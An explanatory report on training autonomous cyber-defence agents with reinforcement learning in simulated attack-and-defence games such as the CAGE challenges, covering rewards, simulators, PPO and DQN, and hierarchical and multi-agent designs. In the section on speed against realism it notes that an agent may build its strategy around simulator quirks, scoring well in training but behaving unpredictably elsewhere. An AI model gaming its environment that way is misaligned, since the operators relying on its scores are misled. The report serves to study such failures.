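# Autonomous cyber defence with reinforcement learning: training in attack-and-defence games, and the questions of reliability, oversight and escalation

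## What is autonomous cyber defence, and why train it in games?

Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software that chooses and carries out responses to an intrusion in a computer network without a person approving each one. A response might cut an infected machine off from its neighbours, or wipe the machine and reload it from a clean copy. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no agreed definition when it surveyed the field with Britain's Alan Turing Institute. It settled on a minimum definition of software that does some of the work of human defenders at the speed of the attacks. *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025) distinguishes related terms by the degree of human involvement. An automated system needs a person to start it and follows fixed rules, an autonomic system adapts under limited human oversight, and an autonomous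 system runs without human intervention.

Researchers build such software mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions give the best results over time. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) notes that this became the main method over the last five years. Researchers train the software in games, where an attacking program and a defending program compete for control of a simulated network many thousands of times.

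### One intrusion, step by step

The usual example is a small factory network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the setting of CAGE Challenge 2, one of a series of public competitions for defensive software. The network has three parts: office computers, the servers that support them, and the operational machines that keep the factory running, including one critical server.

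The intruder begins with full control of one office computer. From there it lists the other machines within reach, then probes one for running services and open ports. It exploits a flaw in one of those services to gain limited access to the machine. Privilege escalation then gives it root access, meaning complete control of the machine. The intruder repeats these steps to move from the office computers to the support servers and then to the operational server, where it can disrupt the factory.

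Researchers call the attacker the red agent, the defender the blue agent and the simulated ordinary users green agents. Green agents complicate the defence because their everyday activity sets off false alarms, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022). *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) uses a later CAGE game in which a green agent also occasionally falls for a phishing message, letting the red agent into another machine.

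The blue agent has these actions to choose from. Blocking traffic belongs to the later game, the rest to both.

| Action | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Sweeps the whole network for malicious activity | Nothing for users, but the picture is coarse |
| Analyse | Examines one machine in depth | A turn, during which the intruder also moves |
| Decoy | Sets up a fake service that slows the intruder | A turn, wasted if the machine cannot host that decoy |
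| Remove | Clears out an intruder who lacks root access | A turn, wasted if the intruder already has root access |
| Block traffic | Cuts the connection between parts of the network | Users lose any service that lies across the cut |
| Restore | Resets the machine to a clean state, whatever access the intruder had | Users lose the machine while it is out of operation |

Restoring a machine is the only sure way to evict an intruder who has root access, but it is slow. In the later game, blocking traffic takes one time step and restoring a machine takes five, according to *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024). Removing the intruder is less disruptive but works only between the break-in and the escalation to root access. In CAGE Challenge 2 escalation never fails, so a blue agent that spends a turn on analysis may be too late to remove the intruder.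 Restoring at every alarm avoids this problem but takes the factory's machines away from the people who use them.

### What the alarms are worth

On real networks, an alert is poor evidence of an attack. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 study by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed four years of network alerts at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where a nine-member security operations centre watches for intrusions. Alerts averaged about 134,000 a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from that December, after the centre had begun to block some traffic automatically. Of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period, 1,114, or about one in 13,000, came from successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts. Nearly half were "benign triggers", in which the detection rule fired correctly but on legitimate activity.

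Even a very accurate detector can still raise mostly false alarms, because malicious events are rare. Suppose that one event in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches every malicious event and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It raises about 101 alarms per 10,000 events, and 100 of them are false. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit the formal version of this point to Axelsson and still count it among the main causes of alert fatigue two decades later.

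One break-in at the supercomputing centre shows how quickly an attack can move. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021 an attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password. The break-in itself set off no alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server was scanning 250 outside machines. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11. By then the server had generated 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine over four hours. Four of the eleven successful attacks in those years did not show up in the network alerts at all. These figures come from one research facility with an unusually open network, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

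### Analysts, playbooks and learned policies

Human analysts still handle much of the response. In a typical centre, junior staff sort the alerts, more experienced staff investigate, and specialists hunt for threats and do forensics. People can use context that no sensor records, such as the fact that a machine with a weak encryption key is about to be retired. But there are few analysts. At the supercomputing centre, 65% of the successful attacks with staffing records took two or more analysts to investigate. The centre operates around the clock but has more staff during working hours. More attacks began outside those hours than within them, yet discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning.

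A playbook is a fixed procedure that runs when a known pattern appears. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) lists many products, including IBM QRadar SOAR and Fortinet FortiSOAR, that let an organisation write playbooks and run them across its security tools. Rice and colleagues note that playbooks in production already isolate machines or reload them from an image with no person in the loop. The supercomputing centre also had a fixed mechanism, a router that automatically blocked addresses when certain alerts fired. Between December 2020 and July 2022 it handled 44.9% of all alerts. The attack attempts it blocked were mostly crude, with network scans making up about 97% of them. Nearly two-fifths of the alerts it handled had benign triggers, such as scans by outside security vendors. About 13,800 alerts a day still went to people.

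Playbooks usually depend on signatures, which are descriptions of things defenders have already seen, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. *Beyond the Hype* (2020) reports that signatures are almost perfectly precise against files that analysts have already identified, but they can miss newer ones. Some malware rewrites its own code as it spreads, so the file no longer matches the fingerprint even though its behaviour stays the same. Defenders can write looser rules that match general traits of malicious traffic, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that such rules, which practitioners believe widen coverage, significantly increase analysts' workload.

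A learned policy replaces the fixed procedure with a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the next action based on what the agent currently observes. It can respond differently to the same alert on an office computer and on a critical server, or delay a disruptive action until a second alert arrives. The detection problem remains, because the observations come from the same kinds of sensor. *STAIR* (2026), which presents a planning system for long incidents, notes that playbooks may remain simpler and cheaper for stable, low-risk, one-step tasks.

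### Reinforcement learning in words and symbols

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. The learning algorithm gradually adjusts the agent's policy towards actions that lead to more reward in the long run, even when they bring less reward at first.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give the standard formal version. At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and pays a reward $r$. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history; this is the Markov property. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent seeks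 the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards and penalties count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty that comes ten steps later counts about a third as much. In practice the sum usually stops at the end of an episode, which is one complete play of the game.

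A network defender never sees the full state of the network, because the disk of a single workstation may hold a terabyte of it. The formal model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, which extends a Markov decision process with a set of possible observations and the probability $O(o \mid s, a)$ of each, given the state and action. In cyber defence, a typical observation is a string of bits, one per machine, that marks where sensors have detected a compromise. The agent has to act on these detections even though some are wrong.

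A small calculation shows what that involves. Hicks and colleagues give sample rewards of −2 for a compromised machine, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose there is one suspect machine, the −2 applies at every step while it is compromised, the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, the game runs indefinitely, and restoring works immediately and permanently.

- Restoring immediately costs 1 and then earns 0.1 at every later step, a return of −0.1.
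- Ignoring the alert for good returns +1 if the machine is clean and −19 if it is compromised.
- Spending one step on a perfect analysis, with no reward of its own, and then acting on the result returns 0.9 for a clean machine and −2.09 for a compromised one.

If the chance of compromise is below about 0.6%, the best choice is to ignore the alert. Between 0.6% and 33% it is best to analyse first, and above 33% to restore at once. A larger penalty for restoring would change these thresholds. The learning agent is given neither the probability nor the formula, so it must learn a workable approximation of this rule from the rewards alone. In CAGE Challenge 2 it does so with 145 possible actions and an active opponent.

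Hicks and colleagues see a unique advantage in an agent that learns purely from interaction, because it does not inherit the human assumptions that attackers like to exploit. This is only partly true in practice, since by their own account domain experts usually write the reward by hand, and somebody also has to build the environment.

### Why the training takes place in a game

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. It restores healthy servers and ignores real intrusions, and it improves because those mistakes lower its reward. On a working network, each mistake would interrupt someone's work or let an attacker through, so agents are normally trained in simulators. Real intrusions are also far too rare to learn from. The supercomputing centre recorded eleven successful attacks in four years, while the CAGE Challenge 2 organisers ran 9,000 episodes just to score each finished entry.

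Recorded attacks cannot replace a simulator for training, because a log shows only what happened after the response the defender actually made. A simulator can play out different responses and the intruder's reaction to each. Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021), in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, doubt that static datasets will do much to speed up work on autonomous response.

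CSET attributes some of the field's growth to the success of reinforcement learning at Go and chess, and some to OpenAI's release of a common software format for training environments, known as gyms. Gyms for cyber defence followed. Chess fits the mathematics of reinforcement learning almost unchanged, but network defence is harder to model because its state is enormous and mostly hidden, its users and attackers change their behaviour, and its goals are hard to express as one number. In most cyber gyms, only the defending (blue) agent learns, while the attacking (red) agent follows a fixed strategy and counts as part of the environment.

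### Three contests with one name

Researchers use the name capture-the-flag for contests that test quite different skills. Some are simulated network games like those above. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, for example, includes a small network called ToyCTF, in which an attacking agent tries to take over nodes that exist only in software. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes the original defender as a built-in routine that cannot learn and must keep a set share of the network available. Walter and colleagues added decoys to the simulator and found that the attacker's progress depended on their number and placement.

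Jeopardy capture-the-flag is the most common format among human competitors, according to *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Teams solve separate puzzles, such as breaking a flawed cipher or taking a program apart to see how it works. Each solution yields a secret string, the flag, which the team exchanges for points. Teams cannot interfere with one another and have nothing to defend.

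In attack-and-defence capture-the-flag, teams run servers with security flaws planted by the organisers. Each team patches its own services while breaking into its rivals', and points usually accrue at regular intervals. A service typically earns points only while it stays up, so a team cannot protect itself by switching everything off. Machines have played this format without human help, notably in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. As in network defence, the opponent reacts and downtime hurts the defender, but the defender's main work is repairing software, whereas a blue agent in a network game mostly isolates and restores machines.

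### Where the field stands

Fixed playbooks are in everyday use, but learned defenders, as far as the published record shows, are not. Rice and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. They are only three researchers, and the two surveys they cite in support date from 2023, so they could have missed a recent or unpublicised product. One of those surveys, *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023), described the security automation of its day as hard-coded and built for fixed purposes. CSET, in an undated report, called the capabilities of learned agents rudimentary and expected the full idea to take years to realise. Almost all the evidence that a learned defender could work at all comes from simulators and small test networks of virtual machines.

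## What does a training game for network defence contain?

A training game for network defence has a map of machines, a hidden record of which ones the attacker controls, a set of actions for each side, and a rule that scores every step. The most studied example is CAGE Challenge 2, part of a series run by TTCP, a defence research partnership. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* rules page, the first four challenges opened in August 2021, April 2022, September 2022 and February 2024. All four run on CybORG, an open-source simulator.

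### The map and the defender's view of it

The network in Challenge 2 has 13 machines: five user machines, three enterprise servers, the defender's own machine, and four operational machines, including the server the attacker is targeting (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*). Firewalls separate the three subnets, so the attacker has to cross them one at a time.

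The Alan Turing Institute's *CybORG++*, a developer guide published with a corrected copy of the game, describes the attacker's routes through the network. User machines 1 and 2 lead to enterprise server 1, while user machines 3 and 4 lead to enterprise server 0. Both servers lead to enterprise server 2, which leads to the operational server. The attacker holds user machine 0 throughout the game and the defender cannot act on it, so no defender can clear the network completely.

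The simulator keeps the true state, including each machine's ports, processes and intruders. The defender receives only 52 bits, four for each machine, in one of five patterns:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0000 | No activity detected |
| 1000 | Scan detected |
| 1011 | Exploit detected on the previous turn |
| 0011 | Exploit detected on an earlier turn |
| 0010 | The defender has tried to remove an intruder |

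The last pattern appears whether or not the removal worked. The defender always sees scans and has a 95% chance of seeing most exploits. It also always sees password guessing for remote login, which is the only way into the operational server, so it never misses the most important break-in of the game. Real sensors can miss attacks, and some of those on the supercomputing centre raised no network alert.

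### Actions, and what counts as an exploit

Two of the defender's 145 actions, sleep and monitor, need no target. The other 143 each apply one of eleven commands (analyse, remove, restore and eight kinds of decoy) to one of the 13 machines. Many of these combinations achieve nothing. For example, user machine 4 can host only one of the eight decoys.

The attacker's actions are named after real techniques. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the corrected game, lists EternalBlue and BlueKeep, two well-known attacks on Windows, as well as SQL injection and password guessing. None of the real attack code runs during training. The simulator checks whether the target has a suitable service, draws a random number if the outcome is uncertain, and updates its record of who has access. An infection is a changed entry in that record, sometimes with a process or file listed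 beside it, so there is no malicious program to inspect. Decoys are also entries in the record. The Apache decoy, for example, represents a fake web server, and a web exploit aimed at it fails.

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025), in *CyGym*, a simulator for studying attack and defence with game theory, write the idea out formally. An exploit is a list of five things:

$$e = (X_e, \tau_e, c_e, p_e, \Delta x_e)$$

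Here $X_e$ is the set of machine states in which the exploit works, such as those with a particular operating system version. The exploit takes $\tau_e$ steps, carries a penalty of $c_e$ for the defender, and succeeds with probability $p_e$. If it succeeds, the machine's state changes from $x$ to $x \vee \Delta x_e$, where $\vee$ is a bitwise "or". Suppose the first of two bits records user access and the second records root access. If the attacker has only user access, the state is 10, and an exploit with the effect 01 changes it to 11.

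CyGym draws its exploits from the US government's vulnerability database. It also models zero-days, which are attacks that the defender does not know exist. Both sides know the range of possible exploits, but only the attacker knows which ones it has. So even a surprise attack comes from a range that the designers fixed in advance.

### The attacker's script and the order of moves

Challenge 2 has two active attackers that follow fixed rules. B-line starts with part of the network map and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without a map and tries to gain root access to every machine in a subnet before it moves to the next. When Meander has several possible moves, it chooses in a fixed order of priority: disrupt, scan a subnet, scan a machine, escalate privileges, exploit. A third attacker, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy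 network alone. The defender has to infer from its observations which attacker it faces.

Both sides choose their actions from the situation at the start of the step, and neither sees the other's choice, so the two can conflict. If the attacker escalates its access on a machine while the defender tries to remove the attacker, the escalation succeeds. If the defender restores the machine instead, the restore takes priority. An exploit takes priority over both a restore and a new decoy in the same step. The Alan Turing Institute's team worked out these priorities by examining the game and offers them only as its best understanding.

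Real attackers and defenders do not take turns, and the order a designer picks for the game can change the results considerably. Bates and colleagues tested this in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, with an attacker that strikes on 90% of steps and never fails. When the attacker moves first, even a perfect defender has an average of 0.9 machines compromised at some point in each step, because it can only clean up afterwards. When the defender moves first and has decoys, the best possible figure is zero. Randomising the order raised the number of compromised machines under all five reward schemes tested.

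### The reward and the end of the episode

Kiely and colleagues give the reward for one step of Challenge 2 as a formula, here with shorter symbols:

$$R = -0.1(h - 1) - s - b - 10m$$

The attacker has root access to $h$ user machines and $s$ servers. The value of $b$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine in that step, and $m$ is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Subtracting 1 from $h$ leaves out the attacker's permanent foothold. If the attacker controls its foothold, two more user machines and one server, and the defender restores a machine, the score for that step is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. The best possible score is zero.

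Disruption has the largest effect on the total, since the penalty for one step of it equals the penalty for ten restores. The formula applies this penalty whenever the attacker causes disruption. In the Alan Turing Institute's guide, the penalty instead continues at every step until the defender restores the server, even if the attacker stops.

An episode ends after 30, 50 or 100 steps, and the network then returns to its starting condition. This gives the learning algorithm a finite total reward for each episode and lets it start again many times. But working networks do not reset, and Hicks and colleagues warn that a fixed end biases agents towards short-term wins. Some intruders wait for months or years before they act. Lanier and Vorobeychik model Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that US agencies say has been compromising American infrastructure since at least mid-2021. A 100-step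 game could cover an intrusion of that length only if each step represented several days.

### A short episode worked by hand

A small example shows how rewards make one strategy score higher than another. It uses the sample rewards from Hicks and colleagues used earlier: −2 for each compromised machine, −1 for a restore and +0.1 for no intervention. The rest of the game is invented. It has two machines and six steps, with no discounting. In each step the attacker moves, then the defender, and then the simulator counts the reward.

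The attacker takes machine A in step 2. If it still holds A at the start of step 4, it uses A to take machine B. Every break-in raises an alarm at once, a restore works immediately, and an evicted attacker does not return. One defender restores A as soon as the alarm sounds. Another waits for a second alarm, then restores A and B in turn. A third ignores the alarms and restores A at every step.

| Step | Restore at once | Wait for a second alarm | Restore at every step |
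|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.9 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.1 | −1.9 | −1 |
| 4 | +0.1 | −3 | −1 |
| 5 | +0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **−0.5** | **−7.6** | **−6** |

Waiting hurts the defender's score because the damage accumulates and then spreads. In step 4 the defender loses 1 point for restoring A and another 2 because the attacker now holds B. A defender that never acted would score −15.4.

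If the alarm is false, restoring at once still scores −0.5, but waiting scores +0.6, so restoring at once is better only if the chance of a real attack is above about 13%. If the defender instead moved first in each step, it would not see the alarm until step 3, and restoring at the first opportunity would score −2.5.

Restoring at every step scores higher than waiting, even though nobody could get any work done on machine A. The reward accounts for the users' lost time only through the −1 for each restore, a number someone had to choose. The organisers of Challenge 2 compared simple defenders of this kind with a trained agent. *Beyond CAGE* reports that the trained agent clearly outperformed a defender that only restored machines, one that acted at random and one that did nothing.

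### What CAGE Challenge 4 changed

Challenge 4 is set at a fictional military base that coordinates drone patrols. Five blue agents defend it together. Two deployed networks have two agents each, one for each security zone, and one agent covers the three zones of the headquarters. A contractor's network has no defender, and the attacker always keeps a foothold there. Each zone has between one and six servers and between three and ten user machines, and the numbers change each episode, so an agent cannot memorise the map. An episode lasts 500 steps.

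Each agent sees mainly its own part of the network. An agent with one zone receives 92 numbers. They cover the phase of the mission, which connections are blocked and which should be, two alarm bits for each of up to 16 machines, and an eight-bit message from each of the other four agents. The headquarters agent receives 210 numbers.

Actions now take time, and an agent cannot cancel one that it has started.

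| Defender's action | Steps | Attacker's action | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Fast scan of a machine | 1 |
| Analyse | 2 | Quiet scan of a machine | 3 |
| Place a decoy | 2 | Exploit a service | 4 |
| Remove | 3 | Escalate to root access | 2 |
| Restore | 5 | Disrupt a service | 2 |

After a successful exploit, an attacker that goes straight to escalation needs two more steps, while removal takes three, so a defender that waits for the exploit to succeed will start too late to prevent escalation. The attacker has to trade speed against stealth, because the fast scan has a 75% chance of raising an alarm and the quiet one only 25%. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently discards any order given to a busy agent, but still deducts a point if that order was a restore.

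The standard attacker chooses its actions from a table of probabilities. When it has root access to a machine in a subnet it has not explored, it looks for more machines half the time, disrupts a service a quarter of the time and degrades the users' work a quarter of the time. In a sample log from CAGE Challenge's *Agents*, a tutorial for competitors, the attacker spends 15 turns scanning before it first tries to exploit a new machine, and it has root access to that machine by turn 19.

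The biggest change is in the scoring. Every machine has a simulated user, and most penalties come from work that users fail to do. In the first step of another tutorial example, 14 of 48 users worked on their own machines, 15 tried to reach a service elsewhere and 19 did nothing. The blue team loses points when local work or a connection fails, whether the attacker or the defender caused the failure. It also loses points when a user reaches a compromised service or when the attacker disrupts a service.

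The size of a penalty depends on the zone and the phase. In one operational zone, a failed piece of local work loses the defender 1 point in the first phase and 10 during that zone's mission. If users attempt local work about as often as in the tutorial, taking one machine out of use for a five-step restore loses the defender about 1.5 points in the first phase and about 15 during the mission. The defender therefore has a reason to delay a restore, or use a gentler action, during the mission, when an intrusion would also do the most harm.

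About 1% of the users' actions set off a false alarm, which would mean roughly 145 false alarms per episode in a network like the tutorial's.

### Six simulators compared

Researchers have built many other environments, and the main ones differ in what they represent. Vyas and colleagues distinguish simulated networks, in which code tracks the state of each component, from emulated networks, which consist of virtual machines. The six below are mainly simulators, although Cyberwheel also has an emulator.

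| Environment | What it models | What it leaves out or simplifies |
|---|---|---|
| CybORG, as used in Challenge 2 | Ports, processes, named exploits and decoys on each machine | The network map is hard to change |
| CyberBattleSim | An attacker that takes over the nodes of a graph | Real operating systems; the original defender cannot learn |
| Yawning Titan | A graph whose nodes have a vulnerability score and are either compromised or clean | Individual services and exploits |
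| PrimAITE | Data flows that the network must sustain, and schedules of normal and hostile activity | Attackers and users as separate agents |
| Cyberwheel | Routers, subnets, a firewall, documented attack techniques and detector alerts | The basic defender can only place and remove decoys |
| CyGym | Software versions, exploits, and the jobs that machines have to complete | Real operating systems and fine detail of network timing |

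These choices determine what a defender can learn. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Cyberwheel in which the defender can place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. It can learn to distract an intruder but cannot evict one. A defender trained in Yawning Titan may learn when to restore a node, but not which software on the node was vulnerable.

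CyGym and Challenge 4 represent the network's users most fully. In CyGym each job has a value, a duration and a set of requirements. If a machine cannot run a job, perhaps because it is offline for a reset, the job moves to a neighbour that can. If no neighbour can run it, the organisation loses the job's value. An outage therefore does less harm on a machine with many substitutes than on one with none. PrimAITE's schedules could in principle provide equally varied training, but Hicks and colleagues point out that someone would first have to produce enough realistic schedules.

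### Speed against realism

Researchers accept such simplified games mainly because training takes so many steps. Bates and colleagues trained each agent for between 500,000 and 2.5 million steps and repeated every experiment 25 times, which took about 1,478 processor-days in total. If each step took one minute on real machines, a single run of 2.5 million steps would last almost five years.

Some of the slowness in existing simulators adds no realism. CybORG's designers built it so that emulation could be added later, which according to Emerson and colleagues made the program slower and harder to debug. MiniCAGE, their simplified version of Challenge 2, ran between 15 and about 950 times faster, with the largest gains when many games ran in parallel. To check that the game had not changed, they played three scripted defenders against two scripted attackers for 500 episodes per pairing, and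 the scores in the two versions matched almost perfectly. They chose the pairings to cover the whole game, but a learning agent might still find situations that the six pairings never reached.

Simplification becomes a problem when it changes which strategies work. An agent may build its strategy around a quirk of the simulator, and it can then score very well in training but behave unpredictably elsewhere. The original Challenge 2 had several features that an agent might exploit in this way. Emerson and colleagues found a decoy that the defender could not remove, machines on which the defender's observations often missed an exploit, and a remove action that always reported success, even when it had failed.

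Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists in November 2025, are wary of moderately realistic custom simulators, which can be complicated and still get the important behaviour wrong. They recommend starting with the smallest version of the problem that keeps its essential decisions, checking it against real software, and then adding detail. This is the specialists' judgement, which the paper does not test by experiment. Britain's defence laboratory has funded environments at several levels of detail that would suit this approach. Yawning Titan is the most abstract, PrimAITE is more detailed, Imaginary Yak runs on containers and virtual machines, and PalisAIDE adds physical hardware. Another environment, NASimEmu, gives its simulator and its emulator the same interface, so researchers can run an attack in both and see where the results differ.

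## How does a defending agent learn, and which designs score best?

Most of the leading learned defenders in the CAGE challenges use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It trains two neural networks together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from the current situation. Teams have built many designs around PPO, usually to ease a particular difficulty, such as a long list of actions or a computer network too large for one agent.

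### Proximal policy optimisation step by step

PPO repeats three steps until the scores stop improving.

1. The defender plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the program records every observation, action and reward. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used batches of 100 episodes with 100 steps each.
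2. The program estimates the advantage of each recorded action, which is how much better things went than the critic expected. Suppose the critic expects a return of −5 when an alarm sounds on a server. The defender restores the server, and the return from that point is −3. The advantage of restoring is then +2.
3. The program adjusts the actor so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. It also corrects the critic. King and colleagues went over each batch four times before collecting a new one.

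The adjustment needs a limit, because a good result over a few episodes may be luck. A large change based on luck could ruin the policy, and the ruined policy would then produce the next batch. PPO therefore compares the new probability of each recorded action with the old one:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the actor's adjustable numbers, $a_t$ for the action and $o_t$ for the observation. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ACDZero*, give the standard objective, which the actor's training maximises:

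$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

$\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. Li and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the probability of restoring the server rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The ratio is 1.5, which the clip function cuts to 1.2. Multiplying each by an advantage of +2 gives 3 and 2.4, and the objective uses the smaller product. Any probability above 0.12 would also give 2.4, so raising it further does not increase the objective for this example. If the advantage is −2 instead, the products are −3 and −2.4. The objective uses −3, so the full penalty applies and pushes the probability back down. The probability can still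 rise past 0.12, because the same network handles every situation and a change made for another example can affect this one.

The main alternative in this field is the deep Q-network (DQN). It has no separate actor. The network estimates the value $Q(o,a)$ of each action under each observation, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. Wiebe, Al Mallah and Li (2023), in *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as:

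$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(o,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. If the current estimate is −5, the reward −1, the best next value −3, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, to −4.87. A DQN agent also takes a random action now and then, because otherwise it might never try an action it had undervalued.

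### The entries to CAGE Challenge 2

The CardiffUni team won CAGE Challenge 2, which closed in July 2022, according to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page. Kiely and colleagues sorted the 18 entries into four classes. Single agents used one neural network for everything. Hierarchical agents used a selector to choose between several specialist policies. Ensembles put each observation to several policies and took the action with the most votes. The fourth class contained the only entry without a deep neural network, which used tree search to simulate possible futures before each move. It scored lowest, and it was so slow that the organisers could run only two episodes under each condition.

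The table gives the best and worst score in each of the other classes over 100 steps, using the midpoint of each 95% confidence interval. The best and worst entries in a class may differ between the two attackers.

| Class | Entries | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 6 | −17.2 to −54.0 | −18.7 to −54.8 |
| Hierarchical | 6 | −12.8 to −17.4 | −16.6 to −57.7 |
| Ensemble | 5 | −11.4 to −24.0 | −19.4 to −67.9 |

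Hierarchical agents did best on most trials, but scores varied far more within each class of agent than between the best entries of different classes. The top six entries all used PPO. So did five of the six single agents, whose scores against B-line ran from about −17 to −54. An agent loses 10 points for each step of disruption, so one that averages −11.4 per 100-step episode can allow little more than one such step per episode on average.

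CardiffUni's winning entry was a hierarchy with one specialist for each active attacker and a hand-written rule for choosing between them. It relied mainly on analysing machines and removing the intruder before the intruder could gain root access. The entries in second and third place relied on decoys. A decoy takes one step to place, and the attacker usually needs at least two to find out that the service is fake. The runner-up, an ensemble of ensembles, mainly used one kind of decoy against B-line, which follows a fixed plan. Against Meander, it used a wider range of decoys and restored machines more often.

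These strategies earned similar totals. When King and colleagues reran both agents, the winner scored −54.57 and the runner-up −56.90, summed over the three episode lengths and both attackers. The winner did better against Meander and the runner-up against B-line in the longer games. CardiffUni's agent used more decoys in short episodes and more removal in long ones. Almost every entry scored a perfect zero against the attacker that does nothing, so the agents had learned not to restore healthy machines.

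### Hierarchies: dividing up the decisions

A policy trained against one attacker does badly against others, while a policy trained against all of them does worse against each than a specialist would. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a hierarchy in which a selector chooses between specialists. They recorded how the two attackers in Challenge 2 behave and found that the first four moves are enough to tell them apart. Meander scans two different machines in that time, while B-line heads directly for its target. One version of the selector applies this as a fixed rule on the fourth step and then uses the right specialist for the rest of the episode. Another learns to identify the attacker from the last four observations, with a reward of +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one.

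B-line follows nearly the same path every time, so Foley and colleagues' specialist against it saw little variety in training. They added a "curiosity" reward for actions whose results the agent could not yet predict. The reward did not help the specialist against Meander, because Meander's wandering already forced the defender to explore. A selector built for two known scripts is fragile, though. King and colleagues found that CardiffUni's agent chose the wrong specialist when Meander merely slowed down.

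A hierarchy can also shorten the list of actions. In Challenge 4, an agent that guards 16 machines can choose analyse, decoy, remove or restore for each one, which makes 64 combinations. H-MARL Expert, a defender from 2024, has separate policies for investigating and recovering machines, and a fixed rule written by its designers decides which policy acts. A policy that only removes and restores has half as many combinations to learn.

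The fixed rule works better than a learned one. Rice and colleagues cite scores of −129.53 for H-MARL Expert and −181.62 for a related version in which a learned policy makes the same choice. A deeper hierarchy did not help HC-MARL, a 2026 design that scored −131.6 with two levels and −146.2 with three. Much of HC-MARL's performance came from an action mask, which uses signs of compromise to limit the actions the agent may choose. Without the mask, the three-level version's score fell to −388.5.

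### Cooperating agents for larger networks

Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues write in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that Challenge 4 has five defenders because a single agent is difficult to scale to a large enterprise network. Each defender sees fewer machines, has fewer actions and can specialise in its own part of the network. Wiebe and colleagues add that an attacker who takes over one agent cannot read the others' observations.

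Training several agents together is harder because each one learns while its teammates are also changing. Suppose one agent learns to rely on a neighbour that blocks suspicious traffic, and the neighbour then stops blocking it. The first agent's score falls even though its policy has not changed, and it may learn the wrong lesson. Independent learning does not correct for this. In centralised training, one program learns from every agent's data, and each agent then acts alone during the game.

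Wiebe and colleagues tried both approaches on a simulated network of nine machines with two defenders. They used DQN-style agents for independent learning and an algorithm called QMIX for central training. The attackers aimed to spy on information, alter files or overload machines. Both approaches beat a simple team of rule-based defenders.

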